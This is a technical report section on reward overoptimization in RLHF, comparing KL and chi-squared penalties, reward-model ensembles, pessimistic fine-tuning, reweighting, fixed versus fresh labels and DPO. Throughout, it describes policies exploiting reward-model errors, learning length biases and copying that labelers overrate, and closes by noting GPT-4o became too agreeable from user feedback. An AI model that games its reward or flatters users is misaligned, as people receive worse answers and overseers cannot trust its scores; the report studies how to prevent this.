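| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points with almost no increase in KL divergence. If those scores come from errors, the answers are on average no better than before. Increasing β doesn't solve the problem, because a higher threshold gives the same gain with even less divergence.

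Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The larger one, Starling, has 7 billion parameters. Its scores for 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normally distributed, but its results for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one raised the score from 0.33 to 2.24, but a chatbot would have to move about 13 nats to write it 1% of the time, which would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. Today's reward models therefore seem unlikely to fail in this way, and limiting scores to a fixed range prevents this failure.

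The favorable result for light tails probably doesn't apply to real reward models either. The researchers acknowledge that these models' errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. In the three-answer example, no error is larger than 4 points, yet the true reward still becomes negative.

### Penalizing the ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio instead of its logarithm. The policy then maximizes the average over its own answers of

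r(x, y) − β × π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

The average ratio is a measure of coverage, so this penalty grows with the error it is meant to guard against. If scores span a range of R, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty added, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.02, these limits are roughly 5 × 10²¹ and 51.

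For the three-answer example, the formula gives these ideal policies:

| β | Probability of B (good) | Probability of C (overrated) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.985 |
| 0.05 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 89.8% | 10.2% | 0.796 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | −1 |

The best true reward is 0.985, compared with about 0.69 for the best KL penalty. The true reward stays above 0.69 even if β is 20 times too small, although a weak enough penalty still fails completely. The example favors the method because the supervised model already writes the good answer 40% of the time. If the good answer were as rare as C, the penalty would suppress it as strongly as it suppresses C.

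Long answers make the chi-squared penalty hard to use in practice. In the earlier example of a 60-token answer, the ratio was about 163,000 and the KL penalty was only 0.24 points. With the same β of 0.02, the chi-squared penalty would be more than 3,000 points. β would therefore have to be much smaller, and a few answers could dominate the average.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues mainly apply the idea to DPO, by changing one line of code. Their method, χPO, replaces the log ratio in DPO's loss with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm, and clips extreme values. Xu and colleagues reimplemented χPO for their comparison. On summaries, it won 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for DPO and 40.2% for PPO with a KL penalty. On continuing film reviews in a positive tone, it scored 92.8, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO. χPO's theoretical advantage produced no clear practical gain in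 these tests. Choosing β is also harder than the guarantee suggests, because the best value depends on quantities the team doesn't know.

### Several reward models instead of one

A team can fit several reward models to the same comparisons and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The simplest pessimistic rule is to use the lowest score. Another rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose three reward models score three answers to one prompt:

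| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Strange | 3.2 | 2.9 | −0.4 | 1.9 | −0.4 | 0.57 |
| Padded | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.40 |

The mean ranks the strange answer above the good one, while both pessimistic rules reverse that order. The padded answer ranks first under every rule because all three models overrate it.

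The overall level of each model's scores is arbitrary, so such a rule makes sense only once the scores share a zero point. Subtracting each model's score for the same reference answer from its other scores sets that zero point.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested these rules on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to simulate the labeler. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data, each with different random starting values for its last layer and a different order of examples.

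With PPO and no KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's final quality. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved on the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the plain mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more data, so a team can combine these improvements.

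This setup suits ensembles particularly well, since random label flips don't push all the models toward the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't end it, because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles built from separately pretrained language models did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Few teams can afford to pretrain several language models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the same limit mathematically. If the members share a bias, the ensemble leads toward the policy that is best under the biased average reward, so adding members doesn't remove the bias.

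Five reward models the size of InstructGPT's would have 30 billion parameters in total, and scoring 256,000 episodes with each would take 1.28 million evaluations. To avoid this overhead, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single trained reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one shared network several output layers and uses the lowest of their scores. This has much less overhead than separate models, but sharing a network probably makes the output layers' mistakes even more alike than those of separate models.

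### Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble can only penalize overrated answers if its members disagree about them. Xu and colleagues instead look for overrated answers and train the reward model to lower their scores. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), takes place between fitting the reward model and reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the supervised model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce

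(score of the picked answer − score of a reference answer) + w × loss on the human comparisons

The reference answer comes from the supervised model at a lower temperature. The first part lowers the score of whichever answer currently scores best. The second part penalizes this when the human comparisons support the high score, and the weight w, which was 10 here, sets the balance between the two parts. A score can therefore fall far only if the comparisons provide little evidence for it. The program then samples and picks again with the adjusted model.

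Xu and colleagues trained PPO policies against the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model. The win rates are against human-written summaries:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate without KL penalty | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse without a KL penalty. The resulting policy was good even though its KL divergence from the supervised model was 114 nats, so a large divergence isn't always a sign of failure. A team that uses PET would have to choose a new KL budget or rely on human win rates to decide when to stop.

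However, the improvement over ordinary PPO with a KL penalty was only 0.6 points, so on this task PET mostly served as a substitute for the penalty. The gain was larger for best-of-64 sampling, where the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. On the film reviews, PPO with PET scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. The same model labeled the film review data and judged the results, so there was no gap between the labels and the true reward.

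The theoretical guarantee for PET covers only policies that pick the best of several sampled answers. Picking the best of 64 moves a policy about 3.2 nats from the supervised model. The PPO policy moved 114 nats, far beyond the answers whose scores PET had directly lowered. PET may still have worked there because it made the reward model's scores more conservative in general, but a test with one small model isn't enough to rely on that.

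### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model during the run, using only the original comparisons. They give more weight to a comparison if the current policy is more likely to write its two answers:

w = (π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) × (π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

If the policy is three times as likely as the supervised model to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. With enough data, training on the weighted comparisons gives the reward model that best fits the current policy's answers, even though the supervised model wrote all the answers in the data.

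Refitting after every update would take too much compute, so the researchers did it after every 100,000 episodes. Each time, they also made the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty and restarted the value function. They tested this on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, using a large reward model as both labeler and judge. PPO's win rate against the reference summaries averaged 62.9% over three seeds, compared with 71.4% for two stages of training and 73.6% for three. PPO and the three-stage version both used 300,000 episodes. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeler and judge, the method again beat PPO, 70.4% to 57.0%. The gains on chatbot prompts were smaller, between about two and four points.

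Reweighting may have contributed little. In a separate comparison with a single seed, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the moving KL reference won 67.5%, and the full two-stage method won 68.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move away from the supervised model in stages. Lowering β while keeping the original reference did not match the full method.

The weights used in the experiments were also almost equal. Multiplying ratios over many tokens produces extreme values, so the researchers raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which would turn a weight of one million into 1.014. Flattening the weights reduces noise but also removes most of the correction that the theory requires.

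The three-answer example shows why full weights would be risky. Among 1,000 comparisons, only about one would compare B with C. At β = 0.25, that comparison would have a weight of about 260, while one between A and B would have a weight well below 1. The new score for C would therefore depend almost entirely on one or two labelers. Weighting could not improve C's score at all if the dataset had no comparisons involving C.

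The method needs the supervised model's probability for every stored answer. A team can compute this when the comparisons are between its own model's answers, but the correction isn't valid for a public dataset of answers from other models.

### Learning from the policy's unlabeled answers

The policy can write any number of new answers, and even without labels these contain some information about how its outputs have shifted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* uses them to retrain the reward model after a normal RLHF run. The trained policy writes ten answers to each prompt in an unlabeled set. The researchers refit the reward model on these answers and the original comparisons, then train a new policy starting from the supervised model. The approach, called RLP, has two versions.

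In one version, the reward model learns to represent different answers to the same prompt similarly, which is meant to make it ignore superficial differences. The other version uses artificial preferences. A language model groups the ten answers by meaning. If at least half belong to one group, the program labels the highest-scoring answer from that group as better than a random answer from outside it. This assumes that the meaning a policy expresses most often is probably the best one.

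People preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary PPO to those of an OpenAI model 55.1% of the time. The rate was 56.5% for RLP with similar representations and 57.4% for RLP with invented preferences. The test had 805 prompts, so each rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the differences could be due to chance. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the version with invented preferences. On summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, it won 57.1% of comparisons, compared with 62.9% for PPO, though its results varied widely between seeds. On chatbot prompts, it beat PPO with one model and lost to it with another.

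The invented preferences matched the simulated annotator's choices only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The preferred answers were also longer, averaging 510 characters compared with 449, so they could strengthen a length bias. A more basic problem is that the program can label a bad answer as better if the policy has already learned to favor it. In the three-answer example at β = 0.25, about nine of every ten answers would be C, and the program would label C as the better answer.

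RLP also requires fitting the reward model a second time and repeating the full run of reinforcement learning. Given the uncertain gain, a KL penalty with a small ensemble is a better first choice for most teams.

### Why labelers' errors remain

The KL and chi-squared penalties keep the policy from writing too many unfamiliar answers. Ensembles and PET lower the scores of such answers, and reweighting and RLP try to make the reward model more accurate on them. But all these methods treat the original labels as correct, so none can detect a preference that most labelers share but shouldn't.

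Suppose 73.1% of labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A reward model trained on their comparisons scores the wrong answer 1 point higher. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 0.45 points, so a pessimistic lower bound on the wrong answer's lead is 0.55. With 10,000 comparisons, the lower bound rises to about 0.95, so more data reinforces the labelers' mistake even under a pessimistic method.

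The same problem affects the practical safeguards. The members of an ensemble agree on the wrong answer because they have learned from the same labels. PET's loss on the human comparisons penalizes lowering the wrong answer's score. Reweighting counts the mistaken labels more heavily if the policy gives such answers more often. RLP keeps the mistaken labels and may add synthetic ones that favor the same wrong answers.

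A penalty on drift can limit how far the policy follows the mistake. But confident wrong answers are often common in the supervised model's output, so the policy can write many more of them without moving far. If the supervised model gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, a policy that gives it 60% of the time has a probability ratio of only 2 for that answer, and its KL divergence from the supervised model may be just 0.19 nats. By every measure of coverage, the reward model should be reliable on such answers, and it does predict the labelers' choices accurately, but those choices are wrong.

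## Choosing between fixed labels and fresh ones

Fresh labels record people's judgments of the policy's new answers, which no reanalysis of old comparisons can supply. They don't correct mistakes that labelers share. Collecting them means keeping labelers available during training or between runs, so the gain has to be worth the extra cost and trouble.

### Fixed and fresh labels in equal numbers

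Ziegler and colleagues ran the most direct test with human labelers. For each of two summarization tasks, they trained one policy on 60,000 labels collected in advance and another on 60,000 labels collected as training went on. The fresh labels came in faster at the start, with three-quarters of those due during training supplied by halfway through the two million episodes. Training paused whenever labelers fell behind. Each time the team retrained the reward model, they started from the original language model and used every label collected so far.

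Labelers then compared the two policies' answers to 1,024 prompts per task, with three people voting on each. For the style tasks, each policy was trained with about 5,000 labels.

| Task | Fresh labels won | Fixed labels won |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) | 65% | 35% |
| Cheerful story continuations | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid story continuations | 52% | 48% |

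The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for the Reddit posts and doesn't explain the difference.

With 1,024 prompts, the margin of error on each vote is about three points, so noise in the voting alone doesn't explain the summarization results. But each policy came from a single training run, and runs differ by chance. In the same tests, a Reddit policy trained on 60,000 fresh labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels should not make a policy that much worse, so chance differences between runs may shift results by ten points or more. The researchers warned that fresh labels' three-point lead in ROUGE scores on news articles might also be largely noise. On Reddit posts, the two policies' ROUGE scores were almost identical.

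The fresh-label policies also succeeded partly by copying whole sentences, which labelers liked more than the researchers did. The labelers had some reason for this preference, since the fixed-label policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. The test therefore supports fresh labels for summarization, though two pairs of runs are too few to show how large the benefit is.

The tie on the style tasks is easier to explain, because policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels did about equally well, which left little for better labels to improve. The team also kept these policies within 6 or 10 nats of the original model, where a reward model fitted to the original model's answers should still be fairly reliable.

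### Why OpenAI moved to batches

Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues decided against continuous labeling for future work. Their system collected labels, refitted the reward model and trained the policy all at once, and a bug in any of the three parts broke the whole run. It was also hard to improve one part at a time. To debug the system, they often had to switch it to offline mode, fix the problem there and switch back.

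Collecting labels online hurt quality control most. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, had to adapt its checks so it could return labels quickly. By the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model had sometimes already trained on that person's labels. The researchers also said the online setup kept them from noticing in time that labelers were rewarding copying.

One proposed middle ground is to collect labels in batches. Each batch can take days or weeks, which leaves time to check it. If the problem is in the reward model, engineers can work on that alone. Between rounds, the team can also choose which of the new answers are most worth labeling.

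Stiennon and colleagues used this approach for summarization. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic later collected comparisons in rounds too, and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. According to Wolf and colleagues, they did so because their reward model was trained on too few high-scoring answers to be reliable on them.

### What repeated rounds do to overoptimization

In a four-round simulation, Wolf and colleagues compared ways to carry data and models from one round to the next. They got the best results by pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy from the supervised model each round.

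Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Drawing a mixed sample of constant size from all rounds came second, slightly ahead of using only the newest comparisons. With pooling, fitting the reward model takes more compute each round, but that compute usually costs little compared with new labels.

A team could also keep the reward models from earlier rounds and average their scores, average their parameters or take the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters gave no clear advantage over using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest gave results close to those from pooling the data.

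When the researchers continued training from the latest policy instead of restarting from the supervised model, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave results that improved steadily from round to round, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

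Restarting from the supervised model means repeating the whole reinforcement learning run. At InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes per run, four rounds would take just over a million episodes.

The simulation doesn't show whether a team with money for 4,000 labels should buy them in one round or four. The pooled reward model had trained on 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, up from 1,000 in the first, so some of the improvement came from having more data. But the version that trained its reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the first round's collapse, so the fresh answers themselves must have helped.

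### Google DeepMind's comparison of four methods

The largest claimed advantage for fresh labels comes from a comparison that Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They started from a supervised version of Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model, and collected one comparison for each of 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. The labels came from the simulated human described earlier, a reward model trained on real human feedback. It calculated the probability that a person would prefer each answer and picked the winner at random according to those probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as people's are.

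The researchers tuned each of the four methods separately.

**Offline RLHF** is the run described earlier, in which the supervised model writes the answers for all 200,000 comparisons and the program freezes the reward model before training the policy.

Periodic RLHF is a form of batched RLHF in which the program collects 25,600 labels, fits a reward model and trains a policy. The new policy generates the answers for the next 25,600 labels. The program then resets both models and trains them on all the labels so far. Using all 200,000 prompts takes eight rounds, and the last round is shorter.

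In online RLHF, the current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the labeler compares two randomly chosen answers to each prompt. The program adjusts the reward model slightly to fit the 64 new choices. It then calculates a policy update from the labeled pairs and from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. A second group of 64 prompts, with 16 answers each and no labels, contributes to the same update. Then the cycle repeats.

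**Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF, except that the labeler compares the pair of answers that should be most informative. The program estimates how informative a pair would be from disagreement among 100 variants of the reward model.

All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF for the same number of labels. Information-directed exploration did best, and needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. At the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the labels would cost less than $26,000 instead of $260,000.

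The simulated labeler answered instantly, which people can't do. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means waiting about 312 times. If people took ten minutes per batch, the waiting would total 52 hours. If they took a day per batch, it would total more than ten months.

#### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their best method would match a billion with offline RLHF. They didn't run either experiment. They fitted a curve to the win rate w of each method after n labels:

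w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match the better method grows as a power of the number of labels that method uses. When the better method goes from 20,000 labels to a million, a factor of 50, the matching number for offline RLHF rises from 200,000 to a billion, a factor of 5,000. That corresponds to a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, a million of the better method's labels would match about 230 million offline labels, a 230-fold gain.

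The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested. The formula assumes that offline RLHF would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. If its win rate leveled off below that, it might never match the other method, however many labels it had. The thousandfold saving therefore depends mainly on the choice of curve, unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured in simulation.

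### Fresh labels, the nudge and the choice of pairs

The four methods differ in more than the age of their labels:

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the compared answers | Supervised model | Policy from the last round | Current policy | Current policy |
| How the program picks a pair to label | At random | At random | At random from 16 answers | Most disputed pair among 16 answers |
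| Answers generated per policy update | 128 | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Affirmative nudge | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The comparison of periodic with offline RLHF is the clearest test of fresh labels, because the two methods otherwise work the same way. Periodic RLHF did better, so fresh labels helped on their own. Online RLHF also uses 16 times as many answers per update and trains on the best and worst of them. A team with a frozen reward model could do the same with more computation, so part of the tenfold saving in labels may come from heavier sampling. Asghari and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed to the saving.

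The affirmative nudge addresses a different problem. In earlier versions of online RLHF, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a weaker policy. The researchers instead added a small positive number ε to every training signal. If the reward model gives the first answer a probability p of winning, the signals for the two answers become

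p − ½ + ε and ½ − p + ε

With p = 0.731 and an illustrative ε of 0.05, the better answer gets +0.281 instead of +0.231, and the worse one gets −0.181 instead of −0.231. Two equally good answers both become slightly more likely. One plausible reason this helps is that making an answer less likely doesn't determine which other answers gain the probability it loses, and some of it may go to nonsense. Favoring answers the policy has just written counteracts this. The nudge needs no labels, so it isn't a benefit of fresh labels.

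A reward model was important even with fresh labels. When the researchers updated the policy directly on new comparisons, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than their online method.

Finally, the program chooses which pair of answers to have labeled. Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the 100 variants of the reward model predict how likely the first answer is to win, and the program picks the pair whose predictions vary most. If all the variants predict 50%, they score the two answers equally, and one more label would add little. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, a single label is evidence against half of them. The variants share most of their network, so they add less than 5% to the reward model's size.

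In one prompt, the task was to say whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

A poor rule for choosing pairs can waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyzes a method that favors answers whose quality is uncertain relative to a reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is the best of three and the other two are equally bad. Because the quality of the bad answers relative to the reference is uncertain, the method keeps sampling them and asking labelers to compare them with each other. Those comparisons don't show how either answer compares with the reference. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, this can continue for a number of rounds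 that grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker.

Always comparing new answers with those of a fixed reference policy can also fail. If that policy is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so the label adds little information. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their guarantee covers a simplified problem with a limited set of answers and no prompts. The DeepMind rule avoids the first problem because it measures disagreement about the pair that the labeler will see, but it can choose only among answers that the policy samples.

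### Direct preference training on the same comparisons

A team that can't get fresh labels still has to decide whether to fit a reward model at all. Direct preference training skips it. DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this expression into the usual loss for reward models, with the policy being trained in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss, as printed in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*:

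loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

Suppose the policy has become three times as likely as the supervised model to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × log 6 = 0.18, and the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the chosen answer is 54%. Training widens the difference.

The loss depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. If the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls, but the lost probability goes to other answers, which may not be in the data.

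#### Experiments with the same data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared direct training with training on newly sampled answers. Both versions used the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO, and started from the same comparisons. In the version they called online, the policy generated new pairs of answers, and a preference model fitted to the original comparisons picked the better answer in each pair. Because no person labeled the new pairs, that version was closer to offline RLHF as this report uses the term.

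On all four datasets, sampling new answers gave a higher peak win rate, as judged by a simulated labeler with 11 billion parameters, and generally gave better results at the same KL divergence. The advantage was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for general chat and harmlessness. The researchers tried more settings for direct training than for the sampling version, but they did not equalize computation between the two.

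They then tried to close the gap by improving the fixed data. They saved every pair generated during an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them directly. This helped little on three datasets, even though the policy was trained on the same answers and labels as in the online run, but on general chat it came close to the online result. In another test, they used pairs written by the finished online policy, which were much better answers than those in the original data. The policy trained on them was still only slightly better than the supervised model. Data resembling the starting policy's own answers did help.

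Training directly on comparisons also made policies better at recognizing the preferred answer than at writing one. These policies picked the preferred answer in the original data 60% to 70% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the online policies, but the online policies wrote better answers. The probability that the policies assigned to the preferred answers in the data fell during training with both methods, most clearly with direct training.

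#### How often the policy must sample

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 paper from Meta, tested how recent the sampled answers need to be. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. One copy of the model wrote answers, a second copy trained on them, and the first was updated at fixed intervals. An automatic check scored mathematics answers, and a frozen public reward model scored answers to general requests. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and win rates judged by GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests.

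| Method | Updates between refreshes of the writing copy | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | n/a | 47.4 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Not reported |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | Not reported | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 55.0 |

Most of the improvement came from refreshing the copy of the model that writes answers, more than from refreshing it often. On mathematics, refreshing it every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. On general requests, intervals of 5 and 10 updates worked, but an interval of 100 was unstable. Longer intervals let many machines write answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

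On general requests, answers grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher, and the researchers corrected for this when choosing checkpoints. These experiments support training on fresh answers, which offline RLHF already does, but they don't test fresh human labels.

### Why a separate reward model can help

It is odd that fitting a reward model helps at all, because the model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that offline RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under ideal conditions: the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the policy can represent the ideal solution, and both kinds of training find the exact optimum.

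In practice, the results differ. The researchers trained Pythia models on Stiennon and colleagues' summarization data. They used the DPO loss, the same starting model and the same comparisons throughout. For the version with a reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o:

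| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Reward model and new samples, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward model and new samples, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the gap.

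Swamy and colleagues then tested several possible explanations for the gap. One is that sampling allows better control of KL divergence, which Song and colleagues had linked to coverage. This probably contributes, but both versions here used the same penalty and a gap remained. Another is that the additional samples make optimization easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the sampled answers barely helped, which counts against this. A third is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, but a reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the compared answers came from the supervised model.

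The researchers favor the explanation that recognizing a good summary may be simpler than writing one, and so easier to learn from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning is then limited to policies that score well under a simple rule, while DPO learns to write directly from the comparisons, which leaves many more possible policies to choose from. As evidence, reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than policies trained on the same data did. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

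If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested two such cases. In the first, the summaries were two words long, and adding a reward model raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the preferred summary was the one that shared more words with a human-written reference. Judging this requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Here the reward model did not help, while a second pass of DPO helped slightly.

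These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. A fixed dataset can cover two-word summaries much more thoroughly than long ones, so that result would also make sense if coverage were the main cause. The explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data, but in the experiments the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew. The researchers attribute this to the dataset still being far too small.

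### Which choice fits which project

The choice depends largely on how far the policy has to move. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on toy problems and language models. Sampling new answers generally helped when the starting model was unlikely to write the best answers. When it already wrote them often, training on fixed data could work well without sampling. A team can roughly judge which case applies by sampling 20 answers from its starting model to each of a few dozen prompts and having experts look for good ones.

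DPO suits a team that has little computing power, needs short answers and starts with a supervised model already close to what it wants. It can also be a first stage of training. In the summarization experiments of Swamy and colleagues, fitting a reward model to the same comparisons and then continuing training with new samples improved the smaller DPO policy by almost ten points without any new labels.

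Offline RLHF is the better use of a fixed dataset when answers are long and easier to judge than to write, and the team has enough compute for the sampling. Fixed labels are most attractive for narrow tasks such as a change of style, where a few thousand may be enough. They also suit projects that rely on scarce experts who can't be available throughout training. When several training methods use the same fixed comparisons, differences in the results can't come from different labels.

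*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* gives some theoretical support for expecting fixed labels to work well on prompts where one answer is better than all others by a clear margin. On these prompts, the expected loss from choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons. Reducing that loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes roughly twice as many comparisons, compared with 100 times as many under earlier guarantees for recovering the whole ideal policy. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly and that training finds the best fit. The guarantee may also require a very large dataset if the best answer is rare, because a reward model can misjudge a rare answer and still fit the comparisons almost perfectly.

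Batched RLHF makes sense when an offline run has improved the policy but the reward model no longer predicts what labelers think of the policy's answers. To check this, a team can have two people judge each of 500 pairs of the new policy's answers, which would cost about $1,300 at $1.30 per judgment. Lower accuracy alone doesn't justify buying more labels, because the new answers may be harder to judge, as they were in Stiennon and colleagues' data. Fresh labels are more promising if the reward model's accuracy has dropped much further than the labelers' agreement with each other. If labelers approve of answers that experts reject, the money is better spent on more careful labels.

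A team that expects to need a second round should hold back part of its labeling budget. Two or three rounds are a reasonable plan, since gains slowed after the third round in simulations by Wolf and colleagues.

Continuous online RLHF requires judgments within minutes and engineers who can keep three connected processes running. Few teams that hire labelers can meet both conditions. A company whose users choose between two answers in its product gets judgments fast enough, but nobody has time to inspect them before they change the model. OpenAI suspected that user feedback had helped make GPT-4o too agreeable, so a company that trains this way needs separate tests for flattery and a way to stop training when the model fails them.
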